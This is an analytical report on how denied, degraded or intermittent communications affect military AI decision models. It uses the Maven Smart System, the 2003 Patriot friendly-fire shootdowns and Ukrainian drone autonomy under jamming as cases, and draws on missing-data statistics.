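# Effects of disrupted, degraded or denied data transport on AI decision models in near-peer military conflict

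## How military decision models get their data, and how the links fail

A military decision model is software, usually machine-learned, that turns data into a classification, a ranking or a recommended action. It may label an object in a drone video, rank a list of targets or propose a plan of attack. The data usually come from sensors and databases elsewhere, sometimes thousands of kilometres away. Data transport is the movement of these data over radio, satellite and cable links to the model and to the people who use its output.

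Armed forces expect the links to work badly in a major war. The US military calls these conditions DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited communications. A denied link carries nothing, a degraded one works with errors or at reduced speed, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a limited one has too little capacity for the traffic. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advised the US military to assume that most of its future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or absent. The Atlantic Council, the think tank that published the report, had support for it from Leidos, Primer AI and other technology companies with an interest in the subject, though US defence agencies describe the threat in much the same way.

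Many models still produce a recommendation when a broken link leaves part of their input missing or out of date, and that recommendation can look the same on a screen as one based on complete data. A commander who has to act on it needs a way to judge how much the lost data matters.

### What decision models do today

The Pentagon's flagship system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, gives a detailed public description of it and was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. For a chosen target,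 an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike in the same interface and watches the result through surveillance feeds.

The ranking therefore depends on reports about friendly forces as much as on reports about the enemy. If an aircraft's last fuel report is half an hour old, the aircraft may rank first without having enough fuel for the job.

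*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Iran's forces are not comparable to US forces, so the campaign is weak evidence of how Maven would perform against an opponent able to cut many of its feeds.

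Other models propose whole plans, which the military calls courses of action. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in a US Air Force experiment named DASH-2, human staff wrote three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, 97% of the plans from the best AI tools were viable, compared with 48% of the plans from people, who took around 19 minutes. These figures compare the best AI tools with typical human performance. Defense One (2025) reported that US Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, was preparing to use Thunderforge, a project that combines AI agents with simulation, in a headquarters exercise.

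A staff that takes a quarter of an hour to write a plan can use reports that arrive while it works, whereas a plan that a model generates in eight seconds rests almost entirely on data that had already arrived. The model can use later reports if somebody asks it to run again. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case in which new intelligence indicates that a target is about to move, and the analyst has the system redo its options using only the forces already in the area. The revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of civilian harm. If a failed link had held up the new intelligence, the analyst would have had no reason to ask for a revision, and the first plan would have stood.

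### From the sensor to the commander

Suppose a drone films a group of vehicles on a road. Its computer adds the time and position to the images, but they may have to wait to be sent because the drone has flown out of radio range or its unit is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, a 2025 paper on command and control (C2) by Chan, Santry and Hawkins, treats such breaks as planned and advises units to agree beforehand who makes decisions during them. The three work for American and British defence research laboratories and for the office responsible for the US Army's new command network.

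The images next cross a radio link to a ground station, where jamming, mountains, distance or faulty equipment can stop them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a platoon leader who must report the platoon's position every minute from an area with patchy coverage. When a report fails to get through, the commander's information about the troops' position becomes late or wrong. They add that soldiers often do not realise there is interference with their radios, in which case the sender believes that the report has gone through. The receiver can notice a missing position report because one is due every minute, but cannot notice the loss of a drone's chance sighting of vehicles in the same way, because nobody was expecting it.

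The images travel from the ground station over relays, satellites and cables towards a data centre. If capacity is short, they queue behind other traffic. Software may also shrink or summarise them before sending, which loses some of the detail. Chan and colleagues note that summaries are enough for some purposes, but that training a machine-learning model takes large amounts of raw and historical data, so an army has to move that data to a central computer or put computers near the sensors.

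At the data centre, the report enters data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one record, or track, for each object. Fusion software must work out whether the vehicles in the video are the ones a radar detected five minutes earlier, and for that it needs reports from different places that refer to the same moment. If part of the network is cut off, the software must either wait for it or go ahead without it. When the connection returns, a backlog of reports arrives all at once. Chan and colleagues warn that if the system combines position reports incorrectly, a track can show a movement that never took place. Accurate timestamps are the main protection against this.

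The model then uses the fused tracks to produce its label, ranking or plan. If an input is missing, designers have usually provided a substitute, such as the last known value or an average. The recommendation then goes to the commander. If the model runs in a distant data centre, the recommendation must cross another link that can fail. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, argued that forces could not count on powerful computers outside the battlefield because enemy interference would limit access to them. Eight years later, the Pentagon is trying to act on the same point. Harper quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, on the need for secure computing in the most important theatres and for containers of computers close to the troops.

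A local model runs on hardware with the unit, so its recommendations don't have to be sent there from elsewhere, but reports from distant sensors still do.

### Why war with a near-peer is different

A near-peer conflict is a war against a state that has roughly comparable forces and can attack satellites, cables and radio links. Between 2001 and 2021 the United States did not fight such a war, and the insurgents it faced in Afghanistan and Iraq could not threaten satellites or seabed cables. CSIS describes a shortage of analysts in those years. Drones recorded more video than people could watch, and some footage was never reviewed. Data from different sensors sat in separate systems with incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls spending about 97% of the time getting data together and 3% analysing it. Maven addressed that problem by joining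 many feeds in one place, which also means a commander can lose more when the feeds stop.

China could attack many of these links. *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (ANI, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency on Chinese and Russian means of degrading or destroying other countries' space services. These range "from kinetic destruction to sophisticated jamming and cyber operations". According to *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* (Altman, 2026), the same report says that by the end of the decade China could have energy weapons in orbit that can take down satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* records that China already has ground-based lasers able to disrupt or damage satellite sensors, and that its military exercises regularly include jammers against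 satellite communications, radars and navigation systems such as GPS. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that American and partner space systems are at risk in every class of orbit. All these assessments come from one side, and from institutions that also ask Congress for money to meet the threat. They concern what China could do, since no war between the two countries has tested it. Seabed cables, an older vulnerability, carry nearly all data between continents, and a navy can cut them.

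Both countries have nevertheless built their plans for such a war on data links. The American concept, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), aims to connect sensors and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) reported that a first basic version was in use, and Maven has since become a core part of it. The Chinese counterpart is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes as China's core operational concept. An integrated network would gather data from all domains, AI would analyse it quickly, and commanders would use the results to find and exploit weak points in the American system. Demarest describes the concept as either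 China's version of CJADC2 or a countermeasure to it. Each side relies on its network to find targets and direct fire, so each has a strong reason to attack the other's.

Links also fail for reasons other than enemy action. Chan and colleagues list environmental and technical causes, as well as policy, meaning rules and decisions about who may share what. When a partner withholds data, a model loses it just as it would through jamming. ANI reports that Ukrainian forces' ability to target Russian troops fell at once when the United States restricted access to Starshield, a military satellite network.

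### Missing, late and false data

Data is missing if it has not reached the model by the time of the recommendation, and late if it has arrived but so long after the observation that the situation may have changed. Late data is harder to notice because the field on the screen shows a value.

False data is a separate problem from missing and late data, which are the concern here. Kott distinguishes an adversary that jams the channels between machines from one that presents the machines with misleading information, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list falsified sensor data as a way to make a system misidentify a target. A false report may arrive on time and leave no gap, so checking how much data came through will not reveal it. Defences against false data, such as authenticating the sender or comparing independent sensors, are not covered here. The two problems can overlap, since a correct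 position report from an hour ago becomes false if the software treats it as current.

Measuring the loss from a failed link requires comparing accessible data with received data. Accessible data is the data in friendly systems that the model would have received had the links worked. Received data is the part of that data that the model had when it made its recommendation.

```
Events in the world
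    |    (no sensor observed some of them)
    v
ACCESSIBLE DATA
held in friendly systems
    |    (links jammed, cut, overloaded or slow)
    v
RECEIVED DATA
in the model at the moment of recommendation
    |
    v
Recommendation --> commander
```

A model can receive all the accessible data and still miss something vital, such as a vehicle that no sensor observed or a report that secrecy rules would have kept from the model even over a perfect link. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns commanders that sensor availability and enemy deception skew the data before any link carries it.

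For example, a model must determine whether an aircraft approaching an air-defence unit is friendly or hostile. The unit's own radar supplies a track with position, speed and height. Another part of the friendly network holds an identification report on the same aircraft, but the report has not arrived, so it is part of the accessible data but not the received data. The model can still give an answer from the track alone, but how far to trust that answer depends partly on why the report is missing.

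### Why the report is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what its absence depends on, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

Data is *missing completely at random* when its chance of being lost does not depend on its content or on anything else in the data. A radio with a loose connection that drops a fraction of messages, whatever they contain, comes close to this. If an aircraft's identification report is lost this way, the model has less information, but the loss is no clue to what the aircraft is.

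Data is *missing at random* when its chance of being lost depends only on data the model has received. For example, reports on aircraft behind a certain ridge may often be lost, equally for friendly and hostile aircraft. The radar track gives the model each aircraft's position, which is all the chance of loss depends on. Among aircraft behind the ridge, a missing report is again no evidence of whether an aircraft is hostile. The model can correct for the losses by taking position into account, but it may go wrong if it ignores position and hostile aircraft tend to come from behind the ridge.

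Data is *missing not at random* when its chance of being lost depends on what it would have contained, even after accounting for all the data received. For example, if reports on hostile aircraft are lost more often than reports on friendly aircraft with the same track, the reports that arrive will understate the share of aircraft that are hostile.

The distinction has a simple form in probability. Let the odds be the probability that the aircraft is hostile divided by the probability that it is friendly. Then:

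odds given the track and the silence = odds given the track × P(silence | hostile, track) ÷ P(silence | friendly, track)

P(silence | hostile, track) is the probability that no report arrives if an aircraft with this track is hostile. If data is missing completely at random, or at random given the track, this equals the probability of silence for a non-hostile aircraft with the same track. The two probabilities then cancel in the odds that the aircraft is hostile, so the model can ignore the silence. If data is missing not at random, the probabilities differ, and a model that ignores the silence will give the wrong odds even if it handles the track perfectly.

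Data lost to jamming are usually missing not at random, because the opponent chooses when and where to jam. This can happen even if the opponent cannot read any messages. If it jams a sector while its own aircraft fly through, reports on those aircraft are lost more often because the jamming and the attack follow the same plan. The loss is closer to missing at random if the jamming covers a known area for a known time, affects every report alike, and the model has a record of all this. Friendly behaviour can also make data missing not at random, because the units close to the enemy, whose reports matter most, are the most likely to keep radio silence or be too busy to report.

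The meaning of a missing report also depends on what the jamming blocks. If jamming hides the approach of the opponent's aircraft, a missing report makes a hostile aircraft more likely. If it mainly blocks the channel on which friendly aircraft identify themselves, friendly aircraft go silent as well, and a model that scores silence as a sign of hostility will recommend firing on them. A unit cannot tell which is happening from the received data alone, because the information that would distinguish the two cases was in the lost reports. It can usually check only after the links are restored, by comparing the data the model had with what the rest of the network held.

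## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003: automatic identification without a data link

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The unit that fired in the first incident lacked its data link, and investigators later examined what its crew would have known with the link.

Both units used Patriot, a system of radars, computers and missile launchers that defends an area against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects that its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

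Patriot also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground unit sends a radio query and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. IFF has several modes, including Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

### The loss of the Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first incident. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight towards the Patriot crew. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply.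 The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The software had classified the object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado could meet them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

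The battery was operating on its own because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery that had voice and data links. It also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could query the Tornado only in Mode 4. The board believed the lack of its own links might have made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

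The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and there was no warning of it in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any query during the mission. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado crew could not follow them because they did not know about the failure. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation identified the transponder as the cause and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

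### Whether the missing data would have changed the decision

The inquiry's findings are enough to list roughly which data was present and which was missing at the moment of firing. Some of the missing data was accessible, and some did not exist anywhere.

| Data | Who held it | Did the battery have it? | Probable effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar track of the Tornado | The battery | Yes | Matched the criteria for a missile |
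| Wider air picture | Headquarters and other units | Not in full; the battery had only a radio relay | Would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Mode 1 codes | Other coalition units | No | Would have allowed a second kind of query |
| Mode 4 reply | Nobody, because the transponder sent none | No | Would have prevented the firing |
| Warning of the transponder fault | Nobody | No | Would have let the Tornado's crew use the procedures for failed IFF |

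The board was sure that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the firing. But the fault was in the aircraft, so perfect links between the ground units would not have supplied the reply.

The board of inquiry was less certain about the wider air picture, but thought a better understanding of it would probably have improved the crew's chances of identifying the Tornado as friendly without a working IFF. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to the base, and it was one of a pair. A picture that included the earlier part of its flight could have shown both.

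This information would have helped the crew more than the software. The criteria the board described relied on the flight profile and the IFF response, so the missile symbol would probably have stayed on the screen. The crew would have had a reason to doubt it, but only about a minute to act on that doubt. The missing information therefore probably mattered, though nobody has calculated the chance that the crew would have fired anyway.

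It is less clear that the Mode 1 codes would have prevented the accident. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied to a Mode 1 query either. The board still concluded that the lack of codes had made the accident more likely.

The crew also had to decide how much weight to give the lack of a transponder reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It also counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, compared with nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles.

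If transponders had failed to answer on 1% of sorties, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would have been 410 silent friendly sorties, or about 46 for every missile. A missing reply would then have been poor evidence that an object was hostile, and Patriot would have had to rely almost entirely on flight profile to tell missiles from aircraft. The comparison is crude, since Patriot radars did not see every sortie and the Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. Still, it shows why broad criteria for identifying missiles were dangerous when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

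### The F/A-18 and the tracks that nobody combined

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit near Karbala, in central Iraq, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An identification of the aircraft as friendly was available before the unit fired.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes two F/A-18s flying south after a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 radar surveillance aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but treated them as unknown and did not associate its tracks with the E-3's. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending. The operator had not been monitoring the available information, including the friendly identification, and ordered the firing units into operation without examining the track. The system fired automatically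 a few seconds later.

The friendly identification was probably received, but software or an operator still had to recognise that the E-3's report and Patriot's unknown track referred to the same aircraft. Counting the reports that arrived would not have revealed this problem, and a faster link would not have fixed it. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the battery lacked much of the wider air picture.

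The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings, which show another way that combining reports can go wrong. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

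A second report adds confidence only if it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the first. These batteries used the same type of radar and software, so they may well have shared an error, although Central Command's summary did not explain what caused the mistake. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

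Hawley instead attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars and thinks no real object was behind it. In his account, the interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. If he is right, false data started the chain of events, and joining the E-3's report to the jet's track would not have removed the false missile track. A check of the friendly aircraft in the area might still have given the operators a reason to hold fire.

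The Defense Science Board found that the problem extended beyond Patriot. The links, track matching and information architecture needed to combine data from different air-defence systems were "simply not there", though planners tended to assume that such sharing was routine. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases that link was weak. The board therefore treated moving the data and combining it as parts of the same shortfall.

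### Why the operators trusted the classification

The Ministry of Defence found that the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and its operators' training to trust the software. The Board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

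The crews had some reason to trust Patriot, which engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. Success against ballistic missiles was little evidence of how well the software could recognise a friendly jet.

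Hawley traces the excessive trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army relied more on automatic mode and reduced crews' training and experience. He had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account partly vindicates his own advice, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Long quiet periods make the problem worse, and Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the incidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

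The loss of the F/A-18 shows how an extra human step can fail. After the Tornado incident, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system could fire. According to Hawley, the officer directing the units on 2 April ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. Nobody had used the pause created by the standby rule to compare the missile track with the E-3's report.

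CSET has since recommended requiring operators who use AI decision support in lethal operations to pass examinations and obtain an official qualification. The examinations could include cases in which the software gives a confident label while a source of identification is missing.

### How far the case applies to a near-peer war

Patriot's classifier followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so investigators could examine its criteria and see why a descending Tornado met them. It can be much harder to find out how a missing input affected a machine-learned classifier's answer. The Tornado case is therefore better evidence about how people use an automatic label than about how modern models behave when data is missing.

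The battery lacked data because of a shipping delay and a faulty transponder, not jamming, so Iraq did not choose which data the battery lost. The crew could know from the start that they lacked their communications equipment, and their commanders could have given isolated batteries stricter rules for firing. Jamming can begin in the middle of an engagement, when there is little time to change the rules.

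Iraq was not a near-peer adversary. It had few missiles to fire and the coalition controlled the air, so a more cautious firing policy would have exposed troops to fairly little additional risk. Against China or Russia, hostile aircraft and missiles would make up a larger share of what a radar detects, and a minute's delay could get the battery destroyed. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and air attacks, but still recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

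### What changed afterwards

After the second incident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. The coalition avoided the consequences because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

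The Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Both measures addressed the missing IFF reply. The board had found that a reply would have prevented the shooting. For Patriot, the US Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

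Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a later Army manual that permits crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews can still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically do. The manual-mode rule therefore protects a friendly aircraft only if the software classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003 the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and, on most accounts, the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the rule would have covered neither.

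Friendly fire has continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the ship's information team could not help him regain it. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three US F-15s over Kuwait. At the time, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) found conflicting reports about whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery was responsible, so it is not yet clear from this incident whether the changes to Patriot were enough.

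## Drones in Ukraine: moving the decision on board when the link is jammed

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked data because its communications equipment was still in transit. In Ukraine, the two armies jam each other's radio links, and both have responded by moving part of the pilot's work to a small model that runs on the drone. The model uses camera images to steer towards a target, and it can continue after the drone has lost all contact with its operators.

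### How jamming cuts off the pilot

Most small attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which send live video by radio to a pilot who steers by it. A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The pilot may lose the video, control of the drone, or both. A drone that needs a pilot to steer it then crashes "uselessly into the countryside", as Breaking Defense put it.

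Hills and buildings can also block a drone's signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Even a working link can delay the video by two or three seconds. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels roughly 30 to 40 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at an old position.

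Both armies place jammers around the equipment they most want to protect, so a drone is more likely to lose its link near a valuable target than over an empty field. The lost images are the close-ups that would have shown most clearly what the target was and who was near it. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance of losing an image depends on what it would have shown. The loss can also affect later models, because a developer who trains recognition software on the video that came back will have too few examples of well-defended targets.

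### Cable and on-board software

One way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unrolls as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio noise does not affect it, so the pilot keeps full control until the end of the flight. But the cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break. Bohdan, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that he expected these drones to become more common. Published success rates for them are hard to find.

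The other answer to jamming is software that follows a target after the pilot has chosen it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how its version works. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from image to image while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the truck's outline as it moves. Once the switch is on, the drone needs only its own camera. The module costs between $50 and $100. A similar product, the VGI-9, still lets the pilot make small corrections while the link works.

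Following a target is easier than recognising one, because recognition software has to work out what an object is. In the most autonomous designs, it also chooses what to attack. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. That has begun to change. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator.

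### How often the drones hit

The best-known public figures are estimates from interviews in a CSIS report. Front-line operators said that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only about 10–15% of missions, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. According to the report, on-board guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these estimates, but the report does not give the number of missions they are based on, and some of the companies sell the guidance software.

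How much the software helps depends on who would otherwise be flying. CSIS says it makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold, but a pilot who already succeeds half the time would improve only 1.4-fold by reaching 70%. CSIS also says a unit can now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This follows from the same estimates, so it is not separate evidence. A success rate of 12% means about eight drones per hit on average, and a rate of 75% means about 1.3.

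The estimates do not isolate jamming either, since pilot error, weather and terrain also cause failures. Success is also loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily the part they would have aimed at. Guided drones were also still rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year.

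There does not seem to be a published count from 2026 that compares drones with and without on-board guidance. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) says that some Ukrainian air-defence units reported stopping around 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, but this is the units' own figure, and the defence relies partly on satellite links. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* reports that Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026 and Ukraine failed to intercept 658, an interception rate of 87%. Interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the successes. The count covers every kind of air defence, so it cannot show what on-board guidance contributed.

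### What no longer reaches the drone

A drone that follows its target on its own still gets fresh images from its camera. But the pilot chose that target before the link failed, and nothing anyone has learned since then can reach the drone.

According to CSIS, the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to as much as two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at an illustrative 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds. Choosing the target from farther away makes the attack less vulnerable to jamming but lengthens the time in which nobody can correct a mistake. In 36 seconds, a truck moving at 40 km/h travels 400 metres, which may be far enough to take it from an open road into a village.

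Suppose a Ukrainian pilot selects a Russian truck from a kilometre away and then loses the link to the drone. Ten seconds later, the pilot learns over Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield picture, that Ukrainian soldiers captured the truck that morning and are driving it home. Neither this information nor the pilot's order to break off reaches the drone. The same would happen if another drone's video showed a civilian car pulling up beside the truck.

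Without the software, jamming would have stopped this attack by accident, because the drone would have crashed. With the software, the default when the link fails is a strike. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, the link always fails on the final approach, and in two of them the pilot would have learned of a reason to call the drone off. If every unguided drone crashes, none hits anything. If guided drones hit 75% of the time, 75 attacks succeed, and on average 1.5 of them hit something the pilot would have spared. The two-in-100 rate is invented, and nobody seems to have published a real one. It can't be worked out from a success rate, because a hit on the captured truck would count as a success.

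A fibre-optic drone would have let the pilot call off the attack if the news had reached the pilot, which depends on links other than the one to the drone.

### The Starlink outage of July 2025

Many Ukrainian units exchange orders, video and reports through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. On the night of 24 July 2025, it failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX attributed the outage to a failure of software running the core of the network (NV, *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms*, 2025).

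*Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as writing that units flew combat missions without a video feed during the outage and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Polskie Radio reported that another drone commander had postponed several missions. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a system that combines video from thousands of drone crews, called the reliance on cloud services a "huge risk" and said that without the internet the ability to fight is practically gone. Brovdi's account suggests a smaller loss, in which units kept fighting but knew less about what they were attacking.

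The outage affected users regardless of what they were sending, so the lost data were close to missing completely at random. It probably hurt Russian units too, since Ukrainian officials said those units were also using Starlink widely.

### The Russian cut-off in February 2026

Starlink never officially served Russia, and Russian troops had obtained their terminals through smugglers. From 1 February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX switched off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the country's defence ministry. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian analyst, Serhii Kuzan, who said Russian operators had been steering drones onto chosen targets 100 to 250 kilometres from the front and could no longer do so. Some Russian units went back to radio, which one Ukrainian soldier said made their actions easier to understand. Others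 laid wires. CEPA, an American think tank, describes Russian units linking modems and relay stations in long chains, where any single failure can break the connection.

The cut-off affected command as well as drones. Kitachayev (2026), in The Moscow Times, quotes a description of Russian infantry in an "information bubble", unable to tell what was happening to their left or right while drones could not send data in real time. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that the troops could still communicate, but that decisions and coordination had slowed, above all for fire at moving targets behind the front. A report of a vehicle's position may still arrive, but the vehicle has moved by the time anyone fires.

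| Measure | Reported change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combat engagements per day | 338 on 1 February, no more than 200 on 2–8 February | Count by the Ukrainian General Staff, in The Insider |
| Effectiveness of Russian drone attacks near the front | Down 20–40% in February | A Ukrainian commander's estimate, in Welsch |
| Russian capacity to attack | Down 50% | One Ukrainian drone operator's estimate, in BBC News |

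All three figures come from the Ukrainian side, and the only count compares a week with a single day that may have been unusually busy. Other things changed at the same time. CEPA noted that the Kremlin cut soldiers' access to Telegram, a messaging app many of them used to share information at the front. Ukrainian activists tricked Russian soldiers into revealing where their terminals were, and Ukrainian forces then shelled many of the sites. Some Ukrainian soldiers told the BBC they had noticed little difference, or that the weather and troop rotations might explain it.

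Russian officials said on state television that the loss had not affected operations. Trench Art quotes a more plausible assessment from Colonel Ants Kiviselg, head of Estonian military intelligence, who said the cut-off had disrupted Russian command, orders to fire and coordination between units, but that the chain of command had not collapsed. Estonia supports Ukraine, but his assessment fits both the reports of confusion and the accounts of soldiers who saw the shelling continue.

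### The speed limits on Ukrainian drones

In October 2026 Ukrainian forces had a similar problem with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Without warning, terminals began to lose their connection when they moved too fast. The formal limit was 160 km/h, but The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* describes drones in southern Ukraine that lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h. At those speeds a drone covers 300 to 670 metres before the pilot regains contact. The drones kept flying, but pilots found them harder to control, and slowing down to keep the link made them easier to shoot down. At least one unit cancelled missions. Target-following software could keep a drone on its target during an interruption of this length if the pilot had already chosen one, but it would not help a pilot still looking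 for a target.

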